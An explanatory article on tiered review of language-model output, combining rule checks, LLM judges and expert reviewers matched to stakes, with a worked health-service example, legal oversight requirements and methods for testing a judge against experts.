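# Combining automated LLM evaluation with expert review: how to match the depth of checking to the stakes

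## How a tiered review works

Tiered review is a way of checking AI output when there is too much for qualified people to read. Cheap automatic checks cover every output, and each more expensive check covers fewer. A full chain has five tiers: fixed rules written in code, a large language model that grades each output (an LLM judge), a stronger judge or a panel of several, one human expert, and two experts with a third to settle disagreements. Each tier accepts an output, rejects it, or escalates it to a more expensive tier. Few outputs should reach the last tier, and which ones do should depend largely on the stakes, meaning how much harm would follow if somebody acted on a defective output.

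The LLM judge got its name from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which studied the use of strong models in place of human raters. The team had tried this in a blog post in March 2023, and other groups were trying it at about the same time. In the paper's comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with expert-level human raters on 85% of the votes that were not ties, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%.

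### A running example

Take a health information service that uses a language model to answer 100,000 questions a month. The service and all its figures are invented.

| Kind of answer | Answers a month | Share defective | Defective answers | Harm per accepted defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | $50 |
| Symptoms and medicines | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | $1,000 |
| Dosing, pregnancy and emergencies | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $20,000 |

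The service's LLM judge costs $0.02 an answer, catches 80% of defects and flags 5% of sound answers. An expert review costs $20 and catches 90% of defects.

The base rate is the share of outputs that are defective before any checking. A tier's catch rate is the share of defective outputs that it detects. Suppose the judge grades the 1,000 answers on dosing, pregnancy and emergencies. It flags 40 of the 50 defective answers and passes the other 10 (missed defects). It also flags about 48 of the 950 sound answers (false alarms), so slightly less than half of its flags are correct. In general information, the same judge flags 720 defective answers and 4,455 sound ones. Only about one flag in seven is correct there because defects are rarer, even though the judge performs no worse.

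Accuracy alone doesn't show most of this. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* gives the example of a judge that passes everything and scores 90% on data where 90% of the cases are sound. On the general answers here, that judge would score 99% and miss every faulty one.

The 80% and the 5% have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a calibration set: cases that carry both the judge's verdict and an expert's label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, get both rates by counting. Among the cases that experts called defective, what share did the judge flag? And among the sound ones? (The vocabulary is a trap. Lee and colleagues treat a correct answer as the positive case, so the catch rate is their "specificity". Chrome for Developers treats a failure as the positive case and calls the same quantity "recall".)

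Many researchers use an automated judge without checking it against people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used an automated judge, not always an LLM, to decide which answers were correct, and only 14 of those 61 compared the judge with people.

### One answer on its way up

Suppose a parent asks a model how much children's fever syrup to give. The model calculates the right dose in milligrams but converts it to millilitres for a syrup twice as strong as the one sold in the parent's country. The answer is clear and polite, but the child would get half the right dose.

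Fixed rules come first. They can confirm that the answer includes the required warning, contains no banned content, gives a unit with every number and stays under a maximum volume. Code runs these checks quickly and cheaply and returns the same result every time, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends using it wherever it will do the job. Where the output is software, this tier can do much of the checking, because tests show whether the program runs. But rules catch only the problems someone thought to write down, and the syrup answer breaks none of them. Rules can also reject good work. Anthropic describes a CORE-Bench grader that marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…".

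The LLM judge reads the answer against a written rubric. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide drawn from work with more than 30 companies, recommends starting the rubric with a single domain expert, who gives each of about 30 outputs a pass or a fail and writes a critique explaining why. The critiques then go into the judge's prompt as worked examples. A judge built this way can grade things that no rule can, such as whether the answer addresses the parent's question and whether the warning is hard to find.

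The judge cannot check facts it has not been given. *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai account of guardrail tests in English and Farsi, reports that text-only checks often approved responses they had no way to verify, for example whether an aid organisation exists or a law is still in force. Similarly, the judge needs a product table or a search tool to check the strength of a syrup in a particular country. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 once the prompt included a solution worked out beforehand.

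Reasoning errors are hard for LLM judges to catch too. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and a Qwen model graded literature reviews. The model's grades correlated moderately with the experts' on whether a review covered the expected papers (0.552), but the model struggled to distinguish good analysis from plausible but wrong statements when grading whether the evidence supported the claims. The 85% agreement from 2023 is weak evidence that judges can catch such errors, since it concerned which of two answers people preferred. Judges also have biases, such as favouring long answers and output from their own model family.

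The service might escalate to a stronger judge, which can improve results. Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents*, describe a pipeline at the retailer Lowe's that grades about 50,000 chatbot records a day. They compared five open models on sorting records into categories. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.82 on macro F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, and one with 70 billion scored 0.93. A 120-billion model scored 0.91, so size is only a rough guide to performance. They suggest using small judges for daily monitoring and reserving large ones for cases that are high-risk, low-confidence or picked for audit. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for high-stakes deployments, adds that the judge should come from a different model family than the system it grades and be at least as capable,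 but acknowledges that cost or availability may rule this out.

A panel of judges is the other option at this tier, and it delivers less than it seems to. The hope is that different models make different mistakes, so that a majority vote cancels them. If *n* judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member alone 71.8%; on a second dataset the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, where independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been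 wrong.

Using better models as judges does not obviously solve the problem of shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that three frontier judges from different companies, each 91–93% accurate on one benchmark, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding weaker open models to a frontier panel raised the amount of independent information, though the mixed panel still scored slightly below the frontier trio (91.5% against 93.3%). If the judges share a wrong assumption about the bottle, we should expect them to pass the syrup answer unanimously. Anthropic compares layers of evaluation to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the last, but stacked LLM judges seem to miss many of the same errors.

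A pharmacist would probably notice the error, perhaps after looking up the product, but an expert in this example still misses one defect in ten. A single verdict also doesn't show whether a colleague would have agreed. The Lowe's team had people label 12,980 records, but only one person labelled each. The 0.93 therefore measures agreement with a single labeller per record, and nobody knows how often two labellers would have disagreed.

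Two experts can reveal a disagreement, but they cannot break a tie, as Chrome for Developers points out. A third expert can cast the deciding vote. That vote determines what happens to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the experts disagreed. *MERCI Cards* gives two possible explanations. The rubric may be vague and need rewriting, or competent experts may differ on the question, in which case it is more honest to report the spread of their judgments than to edit it out.

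### Stakes and doubt

Whether a case goes to an expert should depend on both how likely the automated judge is to be wrong and how bad an error would be. The judge's uncertainty indicates only how likely an error is. Escalating by uncertainty alone can therefore send experts cases where an error would hardly matter and miss cases where an error is unlikely but would be serious.

Suppose the judge estimates a 60% chance of a defect in an answer about green tea and digestion. That answer is general information, so the expected harm is 0.6 × $50, or $30. For a dosing answer, the judge estimates a 1% chance, and the expected harm is 0.01 × $20,000, or $200. A queue sorted by the chance of a defect would send the tea answer to the pharmacist first, even though the dosing answer has the higher expected harm.

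*RADE* (2026), a framework for routing requests in deployed systems, uses the same reasoning to calculate the cost per request, weighting each class of failure by its probability. It holds that average correctness is not enough where consequences are high. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) likewise treats escalation as weighing confidence against the unequal costs of different errors. The idea is much older than language models. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* quotes the statistician Harold Dodge, who wrote in 1942 that the quantity and severity of inspection should rise with the importance of the characteristic inspected and fall as the quality level improves.

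Some kinds of doubt don't need an expert. *RADE* lists steps that take less effort, including asking the user for missing information and retrieving another source. A single question to the parent about what is printed on the bottle would have fixed the syrup answer.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates uncertainty due to the judge's limited knowledge, which expert labels can reduce, from uncertainty due to real disagreement among experts, which they cannot. On a dataset of human disagreement, choosing cases by the first kind removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, for the same number of labels. Picking the cases with the fewest labels did as well, so the distinction looks more useful than Lail's model. The method is for choosing labels that improve the judge, not for deciding which answers to release. Labeling a dosing answer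 on which pharmacists truly disagree would do little to improve the judge, but someone still has to decide whether the parent gets that answer.

### Two jobs for expert time

Experts may review answers to decide whether each one can go out or to measure how good the answers are overall, and these two jobs need different samples.

In the running example, the judge flags about 5,850 answers a month across all three groups, and roughly 15% of them are defective. The true rate for the whole service is 1.13%, so a manager who judged quality by what the experts found in the flagged answers would overestimate the defect rate by a factor of more than ten. The manager would also not know about the 226 defective answers that the judge passed. If the experts instead read 500 answers chosen at random, they could estimate the overall rate without that distortion. But the sample would include only about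 six defective answers, and about five answers of any quality on dosing, pregnancy or emergencies, so reading it would do almost nothing to protect users.

Factory inspectors have long used acceptance sampling, which means testing a sample from a lot to decide whether to accept the whole lot. The US military used it on bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to use. NIST stresses that the method's main purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

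A check that can block an answer has to finish before the answer goes out, while the user waits. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* notes that checks meant for measurement usually run afterwards or in batches, which leaves time for slower and heavier judges.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a daily sample to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. Risk scores from the models that enforce policy affect only an item's chance of entering the sample. Pinterest never uses the scores as labels, and it corrects the estimate for the uneven chances. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that a health service could not rely on complaints for this purpose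 either.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a similar division for clinical and other high-stakes uses: the judge scores every case and experts rate a subsample. Kim objects to the common practice of collecting expert labels once, using them to approve the judge and then discarding them. The same labels can also be used in the evaluation itself, as long as every answer has some chance of being selected for expert review and the evaluators record that chance.

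## Sorting uses by the harm an error would do

Stakes depend on the use, which means both the kind of output and what somebody does with it. A paragraph about paracetamol has low stakes in a school essay and high stakes when a parent reads it with the bottle in hand. An organisation can therefore sort its uses into stakes classes before the model produces anything, and it should, because defective outputs often look harmless. The syrup answer was clear and polite, and somebody judging the stakes from the text alone might well have put it in the lowest class.

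### Six questions

The person sorting the uses first describes each one in a sentence or two, saying who asks, what the model produces and what happens next. They then pick a serious but realistic defect and ask six questions about it.

1. How badly could it hurt someone who relied on the output?
2. Can anyone undo the harm? A shop can reverse a wrong refund, but a hospital can't always reverse an overdose.
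3. How many people does one error reach? A chat answer reaches one person, while the same sentence in a template reaches everyone who gets the template.
4. Would someone notice in time? A programmer sees a broken build within minutes. A parent who gives half a dose sees only a fever that won't go down.
5. Are the people affected vulnerable, in the sense that they are less able to spot the error or to bear its effects?
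6. Does the law demand a human decision?

The severity of the harm determines a use's initial class. The answers to questions 2 to 5 can raise the class but not lower it. If the law requires human review, the use goes into the top class regardless of the other answers.

Here are the questions applied to four uses, three from the health service and one from an insurer.

| Use | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Reach of one error | Noticed in time? | Vulnerable people? | Law demands a human? |
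|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject lines for a newsletter | Trivial | Mostly | Every subscriber | Yes | Some | No |
| Children's dosing answers | Possibly fatal | Often not | One child | Often not | Yes | Not for each answer |
| Refusing to cover a treatment | Serious | Sometimes, on appeal | One patient | Only if the patient objects | Yes | Yes, in some US states |
| Answers about symptoms | Usually mild, occasionally fatal | Usually | One person | It varies | Some | Not for each answer |

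The subject lines go into the bottom class, even though an error in one reaches more people than an error in any other use in the table. Dosing answers go into the top class on severity alone. The insurer's refusals also belong in the top class, and in some places the law would require this anyway.

Answers about symptoms are hard to classify. Most people who ask about heartburn have heartburn, but a few are describing a heart attack. The $1,000 of harm per accepted defect in the running example is an average that fits neither group. If the service put all 9,000 of these answers into the top class, its experts would have to read 10,000 answers a month instead of 1,000. If it left them all in the middle class, the judge would be the only check on some answers that could lead a user to miss an emergency.

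The solution is to split the use according to the symptoms mentioned in the question. Questions that mention pressure in the chest, weakness on one side of the body or fever in a very young baby would move into the emergency group, and the rest would stay in the middle group. If the question is too vague to sort, the service can ask the user for more detail before it answers.

Splitting a use creates a new source of error, though, because questions can be sorted into the wrong class. Suppose a model does the sorting and sends one in twenty questions about dosing, pregnancy and emergencies to the general group. Then 50 of the riskiest answers each month get the lightest checking. The service needs to test the sorter as carefully as the judge, and questions whose class is in doubt should go into the higher-risk one.

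### Fixed floors

A fixed floor is a rule that a certain use always goes to an expert, regardless of the judge's verdict or confidence. Working systems for code review and prescription renewal have such rules, in the form of lists of excluded cases.

In the running example, a floor reduces the number of defective answers on dosing, pregnancy and emergencies that reach users from 14 to 5. Without a floor, the judge flags 40 of the 50 defective answers, and the expert, who reads only the flagged answers, catches 36. With one, the expert reads all 1,000 answers and catches 45. These figures assume that experts catch 90% of the defects in the answers they read. Defects that the judge misses may also be harder for people to spot, in which case the floor would help somewhat less. A floor requires 1,000 reviews instead of about 88, so an organisation can set floors for only a few uses.

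Another reason for floors is that catastrophic defects are rare, so a judge has only a short track record on them. It could pass every test the service has run and still miss a large share of fatal errors.

Many organisations will be tempted to replace the six questions with a score. For example, the service might rate the first five from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, and take the average.

| Use | Severity | Hard to undo | Reach | Goes unnoticed | Vulnerability | Average |
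|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult dosing answers | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Newsletter of general health tips | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |

The two uses get the same average score, though a defect in only one of them is likely to kill someone, because averaging lets a small audience offset a possible death. Adding questions makes this worse, since each low score reduces the effect of the 5 on the average. A team that wanted a lower class could get one by proposing a few more questions about minor matters.

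Taking the highest of the five scores classifies the dosing answers correctly, but it also puts the newsletter in the top class because of its reach. The procedure above therefore starts with severity and uses the other answers only to adjust it. A severity score of 5 should be enough on its own to set a minimum class.

### Where the law sets the floor

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. It classes a system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a regulated product, is itself such a product, or has a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

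Most duties for these systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, moved their start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The amendment did not change the two main articles on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a person to read each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

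It is still unclear how much oversight is enough. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for technical standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

One of the new provisions works like the severity rule above. Under Article 6(1a), a system used solely for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes is not a safety component. Article 6(1b) overrides this for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if all its purposes are harmless.

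Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes it as a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or significantly affects the person. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

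In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing reads the article as requiring a human who actually intervenes and has real authority to decide. A purely formal confirmation is not enough, so an expert who clicks "approve" on every recommendation would leave the decision automated.

Article 22 may change, but it hasn't yet. The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have dropped the idea. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, lists the changes to the GDPR then in the compromise text, and none of them concerns Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating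 position in October, but that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own.

Several US states have more specific rules for health insurers. Washington's SB 5395 covers prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. According to Holland & Knight (2026), only a licensed or qualified health professional may make an adverse decision, and insurers must report how many requests they denied with the help of AI. The law took effect on 11 June 2026, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts it among seven such state laws passed this year.

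Iowa's House File 2635, in force since 1 July, lets an algorithm do the initial review, but a qualified reviewer or a clinical peer must make any denial or downgrade based on medical necessity, as the National Law Review explains.

Both states let software help an insurer approve a request but require a clinician to make any refusal. That makes sense if a wrong refusal hurts a patient and a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. A health service could apply the same idea, for example by having an expert check every answer that tells someone they do not need a doctor.

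These laws are a poor substitute for the other five questions. Article 22 and the state laws concern decisions made about a person, and answering a question about fever syrup usually isn't one. If regulators treated the health service as a medical device, the AI Act's product route could apply. Even then, the Act would not require a pharmacist to read each dosing answer, so the service would have to set that minimum itself.

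### Meta's product risk review

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is an example of a large company that sorts its own decisions by risk. Before a new feature launched, people used to do almost all the work of assessing whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. In 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that, according to internal documents, the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

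Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Projects no longer get a manual review by default. The product team decides which projects still get one, for instance those that involve new risks.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for novel and complex issues. The documents showed that the company was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", a category that covers violent content and falsehoods. Meta gave a similar reply to Burleigh (2025), in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, and neither confirmed nor denied the details of NPR's reporting.

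The two accounts are compatible, since a change to a teenager's account settings could be trivial, but only if somebody reliably separates the trivial changes from the dangerous ones. Former staff objected on that point. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. NPR reported that Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, among other things. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive said that launching more products faster with less scrutiny would create higher risks.

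Meta replied that it audits the decisions its automated systems make on projects that no human assesses. That is the right kind of safeguard, but its value depends on how many projects Meta audits and what it finds, and the company gave no figures. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, took a middle position, saying that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with human checks on it.

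In March 2026 Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. In most cases AI does a first pass, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and high-impact problems. Manual processes are meant to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti does not say whether experts check every first pass or only some. He reports no error rates and gives no evidence for his claim of better outcomes.

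Which answers are checked automatically matters far more than how many. In the health service, general information makes up 90% of the answers but would account for only about 4% of the harm if every defect got through. Automating the checks on those answers would be reasonable, but automating them for a random 90% would be reckless.

Novelty is a reason for doubt, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an error would do. A process that sent only novel cases to human reviewers would therefore miss familiar features that can do great harm.

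### How sorting fails

The most predictable failure is the one Krieger complains about, that teams put their own work in too low a class. This is one former insider's testimony, not a measurement, but teams have a clear incentive to do it when a higher class means a slower launch. The AI Act leaves room for the same problem, because a provider may conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. When the European Union simplified the paperwork in 2026, it kept the requirements that the provider register the system and document its reasoning before release, so that authorities can ask to see it.

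An organisation can check its own records for signs that teams are classifying uses too low. Two teams may have put similar uses in different classes, or a random audit may have found serious defects in the lowest class. A more direct test is to have someone who isn't responsible for launch dates reclassify a sample of uses without seeing the original classes. If the new class is usually higher where the two differ, the teams are probably understating the harm an error would do.

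The opposite mistake, classing uses too high, builds up more slowly. Nobody gets blamed for choosing too high a class, so people gradually move uses up until the top class means very little. EU lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component partly because they worried that the old wording could make more systems high-risk than the dangers justified.

Suppose the health service gives in and moves all its symptom answers into the top class. The experts then have ten times as many answers to read, and the share that are defective falls from 5% to 2.3%. Without more staff, each answer gets about a tenth of the time, including the ones about children's doses. The signs of this problem are a top class that grows every quarter, a falling share of serious defects within it and less time per review. One remedy is to cap the number of cases in the top class, so that a team adding a use has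 to argue for removing another.

The class assigned to a use can also become wrong over time. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A change in design is too narrow a trigger for an organisation's own sorting, because a use can change while the software stays the same. If a maternity clinic starts linking to the health service, the service's general answers about diet and exercise will have many more pregnant readers.

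Such changes appear in the inputs before they cause harm. The mix of topics shifts, visitors arrive from new places, or the judge starts flagging a kind of defect it rarely flagged before. It helps to give each classification an expiry date and to name the events that end it early, such as a new group of users, a new partner or a new action the system can take by itself.

Small harms are the hardest to sort, because even when each answer is in the right class, the total harm can be larger than the class suggests. At $50 each, the 900 defective general answers would do $45,000 of harm a month if they all got through, which is more than the harm from two accepted dosing defects. Sending all 90,000 general answers to experts would cost $1.8 million, far more than the harm it could prevent, so moving them to a higher class would not help.

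It helps to look for defects with a common cause. Suppose 300 of the 900 come from one outdated vaccination schedule in the material the model draws on. No single answer would alarm anyone, and few users would complain about such a small harm. The pattern appears only when someone groups the defects by cause. An expert can then remove a third of them by correcting one page.

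## Testing the automated judge against experts

The example assumes that the health service's judge catches 80% of defects and flags 5% of sound answers. A real service has to measure both rates on a calibration set. This is easy to do badly, and many of the common mistakes make the judge look better than it is.

### Running the test

The cases should be answers the service really produced, drawn separately from each stakes class, because nine-tenths of a sample from the whole service would be general information. Defects are scarce even within a class. A random 200 answers on dosing, pregnancy and emergencies would include about 10 defective ones, and if the judge caught 8 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly lie between 49% and 94%. If it caught 80 out of 100, the range would narrow to 71–87%, but the service would need a random sample of about 2,000 answers to find 100 defects.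 It can collect defects faster by adding some from past incidents or by asking a pharmacist to plant realistic errors in sound answers. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so they need to be counted separately. Kim complains that evaluators don't usually justify the size of their validation samples, and the number of answers needed may be part of the reason.

Two experts then label every case independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's labels or the name of the model that wrote the answer. An expert who sees that the judge passed an answer may lean towards passing it too, which would inflate the measured agreement between expert and judge.

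Experts also need a way to say that they can't judge a case. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) gave ten physicians and nine LLM judges this option. The median physician used it for 2.7% of ratings on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Two of the strongest LLM judges never used it. The label files themselves are also worth checking. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for models that read images, discarded one file of human labels because it was an exact copy of another.

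Next, the team splits the labelled cases into a tuning set and a test set, keeping questions about the same medicine together. It can revise the rubric and the judge's prompt against the tuning set as often as it likes, but it should run the finished judge on the test set only once. Otherwise it will choose wording that happens to suit those particular cases. Philipp and colleagues had this problem when they tried all 64 odd-sized combinations of seven models to find the best panel of judges. They picked the winner on the same 200 questions they used to score it, and it beat the best single judge by only 0.001 on their agreement measure. They call the result exploratory, and even that small lead is probably an overestimate.

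Finally, the team counts missed defects and false alarms separately for each stakes class and each criterion in the rubric, because pooled counts can hide the failures that matter most. General information accounts for 900 of the month's 1,130 defects, so a judge that missed all 50 defects in the top class could still catch 80% of defects overall if it caught 84% of the rest. Pooling the criteria can also hide that a judge is good at spotting a missing warning but bad at checking a dose.

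### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose the service tests two judges on the 1,000 answers about dosing, pregnancy and emergencies, 50 of which are defective. One is its usual judge and the other passes every answer.

| | Judge that passes everything | The service's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defective answers flagged, out of 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Sound answers flagged, out of 950 | 0 | 48 |
| Verdicts that match the experts' labels | 950 (95.0%) | 942 (94.2%) |

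The judge that catches nothing agrees with the experts slightly more often than the one that catches 40 defects.

Real judges can come close to this. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, caught only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound and passed every sound one. A harsher prompt raised the catch rate to 55.6%, but the model then passed only 74.4% of the sound proposals. Whether the harsher prompt is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

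The usual remedy for misleading agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, p_e, is how often the judge and the experts would match if each flagged cases at random at its own overall rate. The service's judge flags 8.8% of the answers and the experts flag 5%. By chance, both would flag 0.088 × 0.05 = 0.4% of cases and both would pass 0.912 × 0.95 = 86.6%, so p_e is about 0.871. Kappa is then (0.942 − 0.871) / (1 − 0.871), or 0.55. For the judge that passes everything, p_e is 0.95, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

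Kappa can also mislead, because it changes with the base rate. With the same catch rate and false alarm rate, the service's judge would get a kappa of 0.22 on general information, where 1% of answers are defective, and 0.75 on a calibration set where half are defective. A target such as "kappa above 0.6" therefore means little without a base rate. Philipp and colleagues also report a variant, 2p_o − 1, which is less sensitive to how common each label is. It doesn't help with rare defects, because the judge that passes everything would score 0.90.

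Correlation can also mislead, because it can be high even when a judge's scores are consistently too low. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. The study also tested 54 real models on comparing answers with a reference answer. Of these, 36 reached the study's threshold for correlation, but only 27 of those also agreed with people at least about as well as people agreed with one another.

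The catch rate and the false alarm rate are more useful than any of these summaries for deciding whether to use a judge. Kappa is most useful for comparing the judge with the experts on the same cases.

### Could the judge stand in for an expert?

Experts disagree with one another, so it is not reasonable to expect an automated judge to agree with them perfectly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes checking whether the judge matches a group of experts about as well as one of their colleagues does. The test needs at least three experts and 50 to 100 cases.

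Suppose three pharmacists and the automated judge label the same 100 answers. For each answer, the evaluator checks whether the judge's label or one pharmacist's label better matches the labels of the other two pharmacists. If the judge's label matches better on 7 answers, the pharmacist's on 12, and they tie on 81, the pharmacist leads by 5 answers in 100, or 0.05.

The test then gives the judge an allowance, ε, because it is cheaper than a person. If ε is 0.15, the judge beats this pharmacist when the pharmacist's lead is significantly smaller than 0.15. Here the difference is significant before correcting for multiple tests (t = −2.3, p ≈ 0.01), so the judge wins if it is still significant after the correction. The evaluator repeats the comparison for the other two pharmacists, applies the correction and calculates ω, the share of experts whom the judge beats. Calderon and colleagues consider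 the judge an acceptable replacement if ω is at least 0.5, though they allow for stricter thresholds where stakes are high. In their experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets.

The allowance makes the test unreliable when defects are rare. If only 5 of the 100 answers are defective, a judge that approves every answer can trail even a perfect pharmacist by only 0.05. That is well within the allowance, so the judge could beat all three pharmacists without catching any defects. A service should use the modification that Calderon and colleagues describe for unbalanced labels, or run the test on a set in which about half of the answers are defective.

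*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to six LLM judges that graded answers to German law problems. Five reviewers graded 45 solutions without knowing who wrote them, and three reviewers graded each solution. People wrote 15 of the solutions unaided and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. On the 30 solutions written by people, with or without AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers (ω = 0.60) and passed. Two other judges reached 0.40, and the last two scored 0.20 or less.

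All six judges did worse on solutions written by models, and ω for GPT-5.4-mini fell to zero. This result is more relevant to a health service whose judge grades only model-written answers, because a judge that passes a test on human-written solutions may not be good enough to grade those answers.

Still, the evidence is limited. Each reviewer scored between 7 and 21 solutions, far fewer than the test calls for, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call the two passes a promising direction rather than an established result.

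An unbiased average is not enough, because a judge can still misgrade individual solutions. In the same data, GPT-5.4-mini's mean grade across all the solutions was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' mean on a 100-point scale, but its grade for a single solution was off by 10.8 points on average. The reviewers also disagreed with one another, and their highest and lowest grades for the same solution were typically 23.9 points apart.

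### Labelling where two judges disagree

A second LLM judge can help decide which cases people should label. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (September 2026), a study of language models compressed to make them cheaper to run, Ye, Hazra and colleagues needed a judge to mark numerical answers to questions about financial reports. They had DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 grade the same 3,000 responses. The two judges agreed on 91.6%, leaving 252 disagreements.

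A member of the team then labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements, following written rules and without seeing either verdict. Because the sample represented 2,748 agreements, each of its labels was weighted about 11 times as heavily as a label on a disagreement. With this weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%.

Labelling only the disagreements would have taken less work, but the results would have been very misleading. The human sided with DeepSeek in about three out of five disagreements, so DeepSeek would have looked about 60% accurate and Claude about 40%. Pooling all 504 labels without reweighting would also have been wrong, putting DeepSeek's accuracy at roughly 77%.

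More importantly, reviewing only the disagreements misses errors that both judges make. The reported percentages imply that the human rejected the shared verdict in about 6% of the agreements, or around 155 of the 2,748. DeepSeek made only about 100 errors in the disagreements, so roughly 60% of its errors were in cases where a second judge from a different company agreed with it.

The two judges had similar scores but made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. Claude's tendency would be more dangerous for dosing answers. When Ye and colleagues rescored everything with Claude, the models' absolute scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but the significant differences between calibration methods kept the same direction.

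A single researcher supplied all the labels here. This is a good design for a service to copy, but with two of its own experts doing the labelling.

### How much reliability varies

The same judge can be reliable on one criterion and very unreliable on another. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts and several models rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Across the 21 dimensions of the four rating schemes, agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between ratings more than small ones.

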